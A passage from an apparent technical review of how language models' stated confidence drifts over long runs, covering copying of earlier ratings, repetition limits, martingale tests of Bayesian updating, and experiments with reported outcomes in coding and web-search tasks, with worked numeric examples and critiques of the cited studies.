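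In a single run, lock-in can look like drift. At $w = 1$, an observer who knows that the fresh-context average is 82 and sees 100 ratings of 90 will probably conclude that the model has become overconfident. Someone who sees 100 ratings of 70 in another run might conclude the opposite. Only the average over many runs shows that the ratings don't tend to move in either direction. The run averages would also reveal the copying, because their standard deviation would be about 10 points instead of the 1 point expected from 100 independent ratings.

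### What would give copying a direction

For the average over many runs to move, something has to break the proportionality. There are at least three ways this could happen.

The model may favour the commonest rating by more than its share. Suppose each step squares the shares and rescales them so that they add up to one. This is again an illustration with invented numbers, and each step stands for a stretch of several answers. From shares of .6 and .4, the next share of 90s is

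$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = \frac{0.36}{0.52} \approx 0.69$$

Repeating the step gives:

| Step | Share of 90s | Share of 70s | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | .60 | .40 | 82 |
| 1 | .69 | .31 | 83.8 |
| 2 | .84 | .16 | 86.7 |
| 3 | .96 | .04 | 89.2 |

The average rises by more than 7 points even though the questions haven't changed and the model has no new information about its accuracy. If 70 had been the more common rating, with a share of .6, the average would have fallen from 78 to 70.8. The direction of the drift depends only on which rating was more common at the start.

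Many real models would state higher confidence on average if they came to favour their most common rating over a run. In an extreme case, Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68.4% of questions. Because 100 is the highest possible rating, the model's average must be lower, and favouring 100 more can only raise it. The average would also rise for any model whose ratings cluster near the top with a tail of lower ones. Xu and colleagues found that repetition raises a sentence's probability more when the sentence was likely to begin with. If the same holds for ratings, models would increasingly favour their most common one.

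Greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token, can also give copying a direction. Suppose 60% of the questions in a shuffled quiz are easy, and the model gives 90 a fresh-context probability of .9 on them. The other 40% are borderline, with .45 for 90 and .55 for 70. In fresh contexts, greedy decoding gives 90 on every easy question and 70 on every borderline one, for an average of 82. Now let the model copy with a weight of only $w = 0.2$. If the run starts with an easy question, the first rating is 90. On a borderline question the probability of 90 is then

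$$0.8 \times 0.45 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.56$$

which is just enough for the software to pick 90. The run stays at 90 from then on. If the run starts with a borderline question, the first rating is 70, but an easy question that follows still has a probability of .72 for 90. The average over runs therefore jumps from 82 at the first answer to 86.8 at the second. The movement has a direction because only the borderline questions are close enough to a tie to flip. With random sampling, the fresh-context average would have been 84.4, and copying with the same weight would have left it there.

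Xu and colleagues also link sentence loops to greedy decoding. Once each word of the repeated sentence is the most probable next word, greedy decoding keeps repeating the sentence, whereas sampling sometimes picks another word. Experiments that measure drift should therefore use the same decoding setting for the run and the fresh-context baseline, because a greedy run will differ from a sampled baseline even without any copying.

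Finally, the model may copy the change between ratings instead of the ratings themselves. After 80, 82 and 85, it would give something like 87 or 88, and at the average step of 2.5 points, its sixth new rating would reach 100. This is a conjecture, because the experiments on repeated sentences and letters don't test it. Chance rises and falls would be about equally common, so they would largely cancel out across many runs. A consistent drift across runs would need a shared cause, such as a quiz that begins with hard questions and becomes easier. The ratings would first rise for a good reason, then keep rising after the questions had stopped getting easier.

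The short experiments described earlier give mixed support to these versions of copying. Copying the earlier rating would have kept Claude near 87% on Harshavardhan's open-ended questions, but its confidence fell. Extending a trend could have prolonged the fall but not started it. In the debates between identical models, confidence rose without the ratings converging. Favouring the most common rating would have narrowed their spread, as in the example above, where the standard deviation shrinks from about 10 points to 4. The spread did narrow when the debaters knew that the odds were even, and copying is one possible reason. However, these conversations contained at most five ratings, and copying should be easier to detect with more.

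### How far repetition can push

Repeating a line makes a language model more likely to produce it again, but this effect may stop growing well before the line becomes the most likely output. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that the effect does stop growing.

Their prompts consist of a question, one assertion repeated many times, and a cue for the answer. The multiple-choice version asks what poison harms, gives four options, repeats the sentence "A. a Tree is true.", and ends with "Answer:". In the open-ended version, the repeated sentence states a short answer, such as "'Five' is true." The rest of the prompt stays the same as the number of copies $N$ grows.

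Hu and colleagues prove that the model's probabilities for the next token settle down as $N$ goes to infinity. The core of the proof is that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the question and the instructions together have a weight of 10 and each copy of the assertion has a weight of 1. The copies then make up the following share of the average:

$$\frac{N}{N+10}$$

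That is 50% for 10 copies, 91% for 100 and 99% for 1,000. Going from 1,000 copies to 2,000 adds only half a percentage point.

In a real model, the weight of a copy also depends on how far back it is. Many current models encode distance by rotating the internal vectors, a method called rotary position embedding (RoPE). Hu and colleagues show that under RoPE, the score that determines a copy's weight is a sum of finitely many waves, each a function of distance. In the first layer, the average weight over a long row of equally spaced copies settles at a fixed value, and so does the output of the attention head. The next layer then receives nearly identical inputs for the copies far along in the row, so the same argument applies to it and to each later layer.

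The proof assumes an unlimited context window, RoPE as the only source of positional information, internal values that stay bounded, and a block that repeats exactly. A run of rated answers violates the last assumption because a different question and answer separate any two ratings. The theorem therefore doesn't cover such runs, though the averaging it relies on probably matters in them too.

Hu and colleagues describe the limit as dependent on the question, but their proof seems to imply that it isn't. In every layer, the share of attention that goes to text outside the repeated block shrinks to zero. In the limit, the answer should depend only on the repeated sentence and the cue after it, so two different questions followed by the same repeated sentence should get the same answer probabilities. If the question still affects models' answers after 1,000 copies, the models are not yet close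 to that limit.

### Tests with up to 1,000 copies

Hu and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the Falcon3, Mistral, Apollo and Qwen series, mainly on three sets of questions. They checked how many of each model's layers had stopped changing by 1,000 copies. Depending on the model and the question set, 87% to 100% of layers had stopped changing under a loose tolerance, and 34% to 95% under the strictest. The probabilities for the next token also levelled off in the examples they show. For most of these models, the effect of repetition had mostly stopped growing by 1,000 copies.

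They also tried to predict which answers would change. From the model's internal states, they estimated the gap in score between the asserted answer and the original one, and predicted a change if the gap favored the asserted answer. They did this separately for changes from one wrong answer to another, from wrong to right, and from right to wrong. Averaged over the six models, 80 to 86% of the predictions were correct.

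This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the method predicts the answer after 1,000 copies from the model's internal states after those same 1,000 copies. It approximates a result the model has already computed, rather than forecasting the effect of 1,000 copies from the effect of ten.

The paper's own figures also suggest that the test had little to do with answers that resist repetition. Besides accuracy, the paper reports the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted changes that happened with the share of actual changes that the method caught. F1 gives no credit for correctly predicting that an answer will stay the same. If a method with accuracy $a$ never makes a correct prediction of that kind, its F1 score is

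$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

For Apollo-1-4B after 1,000 copies, the method predicts changes from one wrong answer to another with 90.7% accuracy. If it never correctly predicted "no change", that accuracy would give an F1 score of 95.1%, exactly the reported value. The other figures imply that correct predictions of "no change" make up less than a tenth of the cases for five of the six models, and often none. Either almost every answer in these tests changed, or the method failed to spot the ones that didn't. This assumes that F1 counts a change as the positive outcome. If it counts "no change" instead, the method almost never correctly predicted a change. Either way, the figures don't show that the method can tell persuadable answers from unpersuadable ones, the distinction in the paper's title.

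The sixth model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, shows an odd jump in accuracy on changes from wrong to right, from 64% after 750 copies to 99% after 1,000. A process that had nearly settled would be unlikely to produce a jump that large.

### Is repetition a kind of evidence?

Hu and colleagues conclude that repeated assertions do not act as accumulating evidence, because further repetition eventually stops moving the model towards the asserted answer. If every copy counted as independent evidence, the gap in score between two answers would grow by the same amount with each repetition. They are right to measure this gap rather than probability, which would level off near one even if evidence kept accumulating.

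But a sensible reasoner wouldn't count every copy as independent. Someone who reads the same sentence in 50 copies of one newspaper has learned little more than from the first copy. Suppose the first copy doubles the odds of the asserted answer, and each further copy has half the effect of the one before on the logarithm of the odds. However many copies there are, they can multiply the odds by at most

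$$2^{\,1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots} = 2^2 = 4$$

The table shows what this does with two possible answers and three different starting points. The numbers are again an illustration.

| Probability of the asserted answer at the start | After 1 copy | After 2 | After 3 | After any number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 65% | 69% | 73% |
| 25% | 40% | 49% | 53% | 57% |
| 10% | 18% | 24% | 27% | 31% |

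This reasoner changes its answer immediately in the first case, after three copies in the second, and never in the third. Hu and colleagues report the same patterns of immediate change, delayed change, and no change under any amount of repetition. Their results therefore count against an account in which the reasoner treats copies as independent, but not against one in which it treats repetition as evidence and discounts it.

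The theorem doesn't resolve the question either. It follows from how attention averages, so it holds for any model that meets its assumptions, regardless of what the model learned about evidence in training. It also describes what happens as the number of copies approaches infinity. A model could treat each of the first 100 copies, already a long run of rated answers, as new evidence and level off only later.

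This study also differs from a confidence run because the experimenters inserted an assertion about the question the model had to answer and measured which answer it chose. In a confidence run, the model itself writes "Confidence: 85%" after question 12, and that line contains no claim about question 13. It may give some information about how hard the quiz is or how good the model is at it, but that is different from an assertion about the next question.

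Drift in stated confidence may still level off, as the effects of repetition did in two earlier experiments. The probability of a repeated sentence reached a ceiling in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and the pull towards D was growing more slowly by the fifth example in Yan and colleagues' test. If copying drives the drift, the ratings should move most early in a run and then settle. A model that extends a trend would instead keep changing its ratings at a similar pace until they reach 100 or something else stops them.

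## Belief updating when no answer is marked

A model's confidence ratings could change for good reasons even if nobody marks its answers, because the questions themselves can be evidence. Twenty obscure questions about medieval law, for example, are a reason to expect that the next one will be obscure too. But probability theory limits how a consistent reasoner's beliefs can change, and researchers have tested whether language models stay within those limits.

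### Why a consistent reasoner can't expect to become surer

Suppose a reasoner is 70% sure of an answer and is about to check its own explanation. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the explanation will hold up, which would raise its confidence to 90%, and a 40% chance that it will find a gap, which would lower its confidence to 40%. On average, its confidence after the check will be

$$0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 40\% = 70\%$$

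If a gap would lower the reasoner's confidence only to 60%, its expected later confidence would be 78%. That is higher than its current confidence, so it should already be at 78%.

This is the martingale property: the expected value of the next belief equals the present belief. Let $b_t$ be the reasoner's probability that a particular claim is true after step $t$, and let $H_t$ be everything it has seen by then. Then

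$$\mathbb{E}[b_{t+1} \mid H_t] = b_t$$

The same equation holds at every later step, so the average belief across runs at step 10 must equal the average at step 1, though confidence can still change a lot within a single run. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times in a conversation, and over many such runs its average confidence in one answer rises from 70% to 80%. If the model could have predicted that rise, it isn't updating consistently.

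The average in the formula uses the reasoner's own expectations about what it will see next. If someone else supplies the text, those expectations may be wrong, and beliefs can then move in one direction on average. A model that continues its own text doesn't have this excuse, because it generates each continuation with exactly the probability it assigns to it. (This is true only under random sampling, not greedy decoding.)

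### From one question to a shuffled quiz

In a quiz, every rating concerns a different answer, so there is no single belief to follow. There is still one quantity that should behave like a martingale. Let $m_t$ be the reasoner's probability, after $t$ questions, that it will answer the next question correctly, before it sees that question. If the order is random, the next question and the one after it are equally likely to be hard, so

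$$m_t = P(\text{right on } t{+}1 \mid H_t) = P(\text{right on } t{+}2 \mid H_t) = \mathbb{E}[m_{t+1} \mid H_t]$$

When the reasoner sees the question, it will rate an easy one above $m_t$ and a hard one below it, but it should expect these ratings to average $m_t$. Over many shuffled runs, the average rating should therefore be the same at question 100 as at question 1. This assumes that the reasoner doesn't get better or worse at answering during the quiz, and that its expectations about the quiz are right.

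### Legitimate drift from a wrong prior

A reasoner with a wrong prior about the test's difficulty can drift without making any mistake in its updating. As an illustration, suppose there are two kinds of test. The reasoner gets 90% of answers right on easy tests and 50% on hard ones. It starts out 80% sure that the test is easy, so its confidence in its next answer is

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 82\%$$

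The reasoner can get some evidence of the test's difficulty from the questions. In this example, 80% of questions look familiar on an easy test and 40% on a hard one. A familiar question therefore doubles the odds that the test is easy, and an unfamiliar one divides them by three. For simplicity, the chance of a right answer depends only on whether the test is easy or hard. The table shows the reasoner's confidence in its next answer if familiar and unfamiliar questions turn up in their usual proportions.

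| Questions seen | Hard test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 82% |
| 5 | 65% | 88% |
| 10 | 53% | 90% |
| 20 | 50% | 90% |

If 80% of the tests are easy, the rises and falls balance over many tests, and average confidence stays at 82%. If the experimenter sets only hard tests, confidence falls by 32 points in every typical run. Shuffling the questions doesn't prevent the fall, because all the orders come from the same hard test. Comparing with fresh contexts doesn't remove it either, because the reasoner starts each one at its prior.

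This kind of drift moves ratings towards the true accuracy and stops once the reasoner has recognised the test. It should also mostly disappear if the experimenter tells the model at the start how many such questions it usually gets right. In the debates described earlier, average confidence still rose after the experimenters told the models that the odds were even. A wrong prior about the odds can't easily explain that rise, because any good reason for one side to gain confidence is a reason for the other to lose it.

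### Testing models on coin flips

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property on data that models generated themselves. Their motivating example is a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have results so far. Someone asks a language model to invent the other 50 results. These contain no new information about the drug, so on average they shouldn't change the model's prediction for any particular patient. If they do, the model has in effect created knowledge by querying itself, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

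In the simplest experiment, the researchers showed a model 20, 50 or 100 coin tosses, written as ones and zeros, and told it that the tosses were independent. The coin had a 30, 50 or 70% chance of showing 1. They then had the model continue the sequence, and repeated this 200 times. Their main check was to compare the share of ones in the first and second halves of each continuation. A consistent reasoner may produce a lopsided continuation, but over many continuations the two halves should have the same average share of ones. To see how much difference to expect by chance, they ran a standard Bayesian model through the same procedure.

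The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After seeing 50 tosses, most passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed with two of the three coins. Failures were more common when they generated 100 more. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B also generated 1,000 tosses after seeing 100, and their continuations kept drifting towards 1. Copying that favours the more common symbol can't explain a drift that always goes towards 1, because it would push a coin that mostly shows 0 towards 0.

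Small errors may be enough to break the property over long runs. Falck and colleagues point out that if a model departs from proper updating with probability $p$ at each step, the chance of at least one departure in $m$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

With $p = 1\%$, this comes to 22% after 25 steps and 63% after 100. A model could therefore pass a test with ten ratings and fail one with a hundred.

Two other tasks gave worse results. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed after 100 observations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only models tested on short patient records listing fever and a diagnosis, and both departed from the Bayesian reference. They were also the only models with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and they generally did worst across the experiments. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction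 tuning made the problem worse. All the models are now several generations old, so the failure rates may not hold for current ones.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion with open models of up to 12 billion parameters. They supplied all the flips and measured the probability each model gave to heads on the next one. Every model started with a bias towards heads, but the probabilities then moved broadly as Bayesian updating requires. Most of the remaining error came from the starting bias. The two results are compatible, because a model can update roughly correctly on flips it is given and still drift when it continues the sequence itself. A run of ratings is more like continuing the sequence, since the model writes the ratings.

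### Answering the same question up to 100 times

In *From Drift to Coherence* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues used ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coins. They asked a model to write a list of answers to a single question, one letter per line. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B to decide how likely each option is, then write 100 lines, drawing each one independently from those probabilities.

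Because there are only a few possible letters, the experimenters could read the exact probability of each letter at each line, without estimating it from samples. If $\theta_n$ stands for these probabilities after $n$ answers $A_1, \dots, A_n$, the martingale property becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1, \dots, A_n] = \theta_n$$

for any number of further lines $k$. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would pass trivially, since its probabilities would be the same on every line.

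Llama-3.1-8B didn't pass, because its average probabilities on a question from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers before levelling off. Kim and colleagues also measured the drift on 50 questions from three benchmarks, for this model and for OLMo-3-7B, an open model of similar size. Their measure is the average distance between the probabilities for the next answer and those for an answer $k$ lines later, given the same history. Both models showed the same early drift, as did the larger OLMo-3.1-32B.

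The researchers compare the first few answers to the warm-up period of a simulation, which statisticians discard. Their tentative explanation is that the model gauges its own uncertainty from its past answers, with identical letters suggesting that it is sure and mixed letters suggesting that it isn't. On this account, each further answer adds little information after the first handful. But a flat average is necessary and not sufficient for the martingale property, since half the runs could be moving towards B and half towards C without changing the average.

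### Seed answers change where the run settles

Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by asking the question normally in several fresh contexts and putting the resulting letters at the start of the list. Five of these seed answers removed most of the early drift.

They also trained the drift away. For each training question, the model generates many lists, and the software averages the letter probabilities at an early position $k_1$ and a later position $k_2$. Training then moves the early average, $\hat p^{(k_1)}$, towards the later one, $\hat p^{(k_2)}$, which the software holds fixed. The quantity to minimise is

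$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}} = \mathbb{E}_{k_1 < k_2}\bigl[H(\hat p^{(k_2)}, \hat p^{(k_1)})\bigr]$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Both positions lie within the first six answers, where most of the drift happens. This self-consistency loss uses no correct answers. Training on CommonsenseQA questions reduced the drift on the other two benchmarks as well, so the models had learned more than a fixed response to particular questions.

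The table shows accuracy and calibration for Llama-3.1-8B. AI2-ARC consists of school science questions, and TinyMMLU is a 100-question selection from MMLU. Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to its most probable answer letter, not a confidence it states.

| Method | Accuracy: TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA | ECE: TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
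| Direct question | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% | .246 | .125 | .107 |
| Repeated, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% | .176 | .162 | .127 |
| Repeated, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% | .128 | .126 | .197 |
| Trained, five seeds | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% | .157 | .085 | .067 |

Asking for a list of answers lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 78% to 50%. With about 200 questions, chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The request itself therefore changes which answer the model prefers, apart from any updating. The effect also lasts beyond the first few lines, because the unseeded figures come from long lists that had time to settle and often settled on a wrong letter.

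This is a problem for the claim that a settled run reveals the model's true belief. Kim and colleagues argue that seeding only makes runs reach the same final average sooner, because by the law of total expectation, averaging over all possible seeds gives the unseeded result. But that holds only if the seeds are drawn from the repeated-answer prompt, and theirs came from the direct question. Seeded and unseeded runs also differed in accuracy, which would have been about the same if they had settled on the same average probabilities.

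The prompt for Llama contains sample lists of letters, which might have misled the model, though Kim and colleagues report finding no such influence in their analysis. OLMo-3-7B had a different prompt and also lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, from 75.0% to 57.4%, so the sample lists can't be the whole explanation.

Greater consistency didn't reliably improve calibration. Compared with direct questions, five seeds roughly halved Llama's calibration error on TinyMMLU, left it unchanged on AI2-ARC and almost doubled it on CommonsenseQA. With both training and five seeds, the error was lower than for direct questions on all three benchmarks. With training and one seed, it fell on TinyMMLU but rose on the other two. Each benchmark had only 100 to 200 questions, so the smaller differences could be noise. The accuracy tables also leave out a trained model without seeds, so they don't show whether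 training alone would restore the lost accuracy.

Some of OLMo-3-7B's results on CommonsenseQA look like a copying error. Two measures of the quality of its probabilities are the same to four decimal places with no seeds as with five, although accuracy differs by almost 16 points.

### Beliefs expressed in words

Falck and Kim both measured the model's next answer, so neither study shows what happens to stated confidence, which can move differently.

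A closer measure comes from He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, who tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, disputed value questions and decisions about scientific papers. The models reasoned step by step, and a separate judge model read each step and scored how strongly the text favoured a conclusion. He and colleagues then fitted a line through the changes in belief:

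$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \text{error}$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. If it is 0.1, a belief that starts 20 points higher tends to shift 2 points more upward. A consistent reasoner would have a slope of zero. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasts and 0.103 for value questions.

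Noise in the judge's scores would probably make these slopes too small. If the judge scores the starting belief too high, the next score will tend to be lower, which reduces the slope. He and colleagues therefore have fairly good evidence that the models' reasoning favoured the view they started with.

The score would miss the simplest kind of drift, though. If every belief rises by 5 points, whatever its starting value, the slope is zero and the whole change appears in $\beta_0$. Strong beliefs can also rise and weak ones fall while the average stays the same, so a test for drift in stated confidence needs both the slope and $\beta_0$.

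The beliefs a model reports on request can also break more basic rules of probability. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half of 30 scenarios. The models' updates diverged substantially from exact Bayesian updates after only a few experimental results. They were closer to Bayesian when the models used their built-in reasoning modes, so an experiment on drift should compare runs with and without reasoning.

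### A copying urn makes the same predictions

Passing a martingale test would still leave the cause of the ratings open. A Pólya urn, a standard example in probability theory, shows why. An urn contains three balls marked 90 and two marked 70. Someone draws a ball at random, writes down its number as the next confidence rating, and returns it with an extra ball of the same number. After $n$ draws, of which $k$ were 90, the chance of drawing another 90 is

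$$\frac{3+k}{5+n}$$

The urn only copies. Ratings that have come up often become more likely, and the current question plays no part.

After any history of ratings, the urn gives the same probability of a 90 as a Bayesian reasoner that believes some fixed but unknown share $\theta$ of the questions deserve a 90 and the rest a 70. The prior for $\theta$ is a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 2, which has a mean of 0.6, and the reasoner treats each rating so far as a sample from the quiz. By the formula that Gupta and colleagues use for coin flips, its expected share of 90s after $k$ of them in $n$ ratings is $(3+k)/(5+n)$.

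Both therefore pass the martingale test. After three 90s in a row, for example, the probability of another is 6/8, or 0.75. If 90 does come up, the probability rises to 7/9, and if 70 comes up, it falls to 6/9. The average is

$$0.75 \times \tfrac{7}{9} + 0.25 \times \tfrac{6}{9} = 0.75$$

The urn is the copying model from the previous section with a copying weight that grows over the run. After $n$ ratings the weight is $w = n/(5+n)$, so it is zero at the first rating, one half after five ratings and 0.95 after 95. With a fixed weight, the model no longer matches the Bayesian reasoner exactly.

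Copying that favours recent ratings can pass the test too. Gupta and colleagues found that some models' coin-flip predictions fit better if older flips count for less. In their formula, each new flip multiplies the existing counts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 before adding the new result. If $p = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ is the present probability of heads, the expected next one is

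$$\frac{\gamma\alpha + p}{\gamma(\alpha+\beta) + 1} = p$$

so there is still no average trend. But if such a system feeds on its own output, it eventually repeats a single result forever.

The results with repeated answers don't distinguish the urn from the Bayesian reasoner. Both predict the flat average seen once the lists had settled. Neither predicts the drift over the first five answers, so something else must have caused it, perhaps the unusual instruction. The results with seeds are equally ambiguous. Llama's accuracy with five seeds was within 0.2 points of its accuracy on direct questions on all three benchmarks. A model that merely copied the seeds would produce this match, because five answers to the direct question usually have the same majority as the model's normal answer. A model that learned about its own preferences from the seeds would also produce it.

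An experimenter can separate the two explanations only by changing the history. If the experimenter lowers the earlier ratings in a transcript but leaves the questions and answers alone, a model that copies its earlier ratings will give lower ratings from then on. A model that judges the quiz by its questions won't, because it derived the original ratings from those questions, so the ratings add no information. If the experimenter instead makes the earlier questions harder and keeps the old ratings, the second model's confidence should fall and the copying model's should stay the same.

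A model that reasons might also use its old ratings as a summary of how hard the questions were. It would then follow the lowered ratings just as a model that copies them does. Telling the model that a random-number generator produced the ratings should end their influence if it is reasoning, but would probably have less effect if it is copying.

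## Belief updating when results are reported

Learning which answers were right gives a model a much stronger reason to change its confidence than seeing the questions alone. If a model states about 80% confidence in its answers and then learns that only three of its first ten were right, its stated confidence should fall by an amount that can be calculated with probability theory.

### How far ten results should move a rating

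A Beta distribution can again serve as the prior, this time for the share of questions the model gets right. With parameters 8 and 2, it has a mean of .80 and carries the weight of ten marked answers, eight of them right. New results simply add to these counts. After three right answers and seven wrong ones, the expected share is

$$\frac{8+3}{(8+2)+10} = \frac{11}{20} = .55$$

A consistent reasoner with this prior would rate its next answers at 55% on average, rating easy questions higher and hard ones lower. A model that keeps giving 80% has either not used the results or started with a much firmer prior. The table shows the expected share for three priors that all start at 80%.

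| Prior | Weight in marked answers | After 3 right of 10 | After 30 right of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | 10 | 55% | 35% |
| Beta(80, 20) | 100 | 75% | 55% |
| Beta(800, 200) | 1,000 | 80% | 75% |

To stay at 80% confidence after getting three out of ten answers right, the model would need a prior worth about 1,000 marked answers. It would also have to attribute the score to bad luck, although a model that really gets 80% right would score three or fewer out of ten less than once in 1,000 tries.

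A single wrong answer should also move a confident reasoner more than a right one. Starting from Beta(8, 2), a right answer raises the expected share of right answers from 80% to 82%, and a wrong one lowers it to 73%. The martingale property still holds, because the reasoner expects four right answers for every wrong one, so the average estimate after the next result is still 80%.

### Nine contracts with reported outcomes

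In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how well models predict their own success at programming. In the baseline experiment, which came first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it, one task per prompt. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve.

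In the next experiment, which resembles a run with feedback, a model receives nine coding contracts in one conversation. For each contract, it states its chance of success and then accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the code, is told whether the code passed, and gains or loses $1. The earlier contracts, submissions and outcomes remain in its context.

The design controls for difficulty unusually well. Barkan and colleagues collected 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, then used all $2^9 = 512$ possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks. For two models released later, they replaced the tasks that didn't meet these criteria. Exactly half of the tasks at each position are solvable, whatever came before, so a change in the average rating between the first and ninth positions can't come from differences in task difficulty.

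GPT 4.1's average rating hardly changed over the nine contracts. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 reduced their overconfidence. More capable models generally learned better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

The models' decisions changed more than their ratings. Sonnet 3.5 lowered its ratings somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, which is the ideal rate. Barkan and colleagues found that each model accepts a contract fairly consistently when its rating is above some threshold, and that all the models are risk-averse. A small fall in ratings can then push many contracts below the threshold, which makes the change in confidence look larger than it is. GPT 4.1 kept accepting at almost the same rate and made a profit of about zero.

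At the ninth contract, every model's average rating was still above 50%. Measured against the true success rate, that is overconfidence. But a consistent reasoner would be above 50% too. Starting from Beta(8, 2) and seeing eight results, half of them successes, it would arrive at

$$\frac{8+4}{10+8} = \frac{12}{18} \approx .67$$

An average above 50% is therefore weak evidence of poor updating. GPT 4.1's flat average is stronger evidence, although copying its earlier ratings would produce the same result.

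The falls are also hard to attribute. The researchers instructed the model to note accepted contracts that it failed, because "this indicates that you were overconfident", and to be more judicious in future, so some of the change may come from following those instructions. No comparison group worked through the same contracts without learning the outcomes. A model also gets no result for a contract it declines, so it gets less feedback as it becomes more cautious. To get ratings from before any attempt at a solution, the researchers switched off hidden reasoning, which might have helped the models use the record.

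### Rising confidence in long coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues also followed ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, through 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, for example to run a command or a test, and after each call it estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem. Error messages and test output gave it partial evidence, but it wasn't told during the task whether its solution was correct.

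All the ratings in one of these conversations concern the same event, so a consistent reasoner's average rating should stay flat, or fall if it started out too optimistic. The average rose for all the Sonnet models, which were overconfident at the start and became more so. A wrong prior can't explain that rise. The mix of tasks doesn't explain it either, because when a model finished early, its last rating still counted in the average for all later steps. Only GPT 4o's overconfidence fell substantially.

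The OpenAI and Claude models also moved in opposite directions on AUROC, which measures how well their confidence ratings separate the tasks they solve from the tasks they fail. AUROC rose over the course of the work for every OpenAI model except GPT 5.1 with medium reasoning effort. For the Sonnet models, it rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their ratings rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so the ratings on failed tasks gradually caught up. Reasoning models did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

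The Sonnet models became less confident over nine contracts with reported outcomes and more confident over dozens of coding steps with no reported outcome. The settings also differ in that the model in the coding tasks keeps adding to its own solution and isn't told to learn from past overconfidence. Still, the contrast suggests that a model that lowers its ratings after explicit failures may not do so when the signs of failure are less direct.

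### Falling confidence in long searches

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered difficult research questions by searching the web and reading pages, making up to 80 tool calls per question and rating their confidence at each step. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77.05%, but only 30.77% of attempts ended in a correct answer. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 64.99%.

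A fall like this can be a sound response to evidence. Suppose an agent starts out 75% sure that its search method can find the answer. If the method works, each search has a 30% chance of producing a lead, and if it doesn't work, no search will. After five searches without a lead, the odds that the method works have gone from 3 to

$$3 \times 0.7^5 \approx 0.50$$

which is a probability of about 34%. Nobody has marked an answer, but the empty searches have acted as feedback.

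Li and colleagues describe one attempt much like this. The agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence ratings over the first four searches were 70, 65, 60 and 55%. It then found a page about Francis Bartels, the right answer, and its ratings rose to 85, 90 and 95%. A plot of these ratings against position would show drift down and then up, and both changes had a cause in the task.

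Agents also switched from one line of search to another at least once in 87% of attempts on BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers. Before the last switch, the ratings had almost no relation to whether the final answer was correct. Five steps after it, the correlation was between .3 and .5. An early rating may apply to a plan that the agent later drops, which wouldn't happen in a quiz where each answer is final.

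Li and colleagues describe the gap between 77% and 31% as substantial overconfidence, but the gap is hard to interpret because their main prompt asked how likely the current step was to bring up relevant information. An agent can be right that most of its searches will find something relevant and still fail to answer the question. If the last rating concerns the answer and the earlier ones concern searches, some of the fall to 65% comes from the change in what is being rated. The researchers also tried two prompts that asked about the final answer, with one model on two of the three question sets. Those ratings were similarly poor at predicting failure until late in the attempt, but this comparison measured how well the ratings ranked attempts, not their average level.

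Another pair of figures doesn't fit the overall fall. Compared with the average over the first 70% of an attempt, the final rating was 15 points higher in correct attempts and 6 points lower in incorrect ones. With 31% of attempts correct, the average change would be

$$0.31 \times 15 - 0.69 \times 6 \approx +0.5$$

or almost nothing, instead of the 12-point fall between the halfway point and the end. The figures may cover different sets of attempts or weight them differently. The divergence between correct and incorrect attempts is probably the safer finding, because it appeared in all 15 combinations of model and question set.

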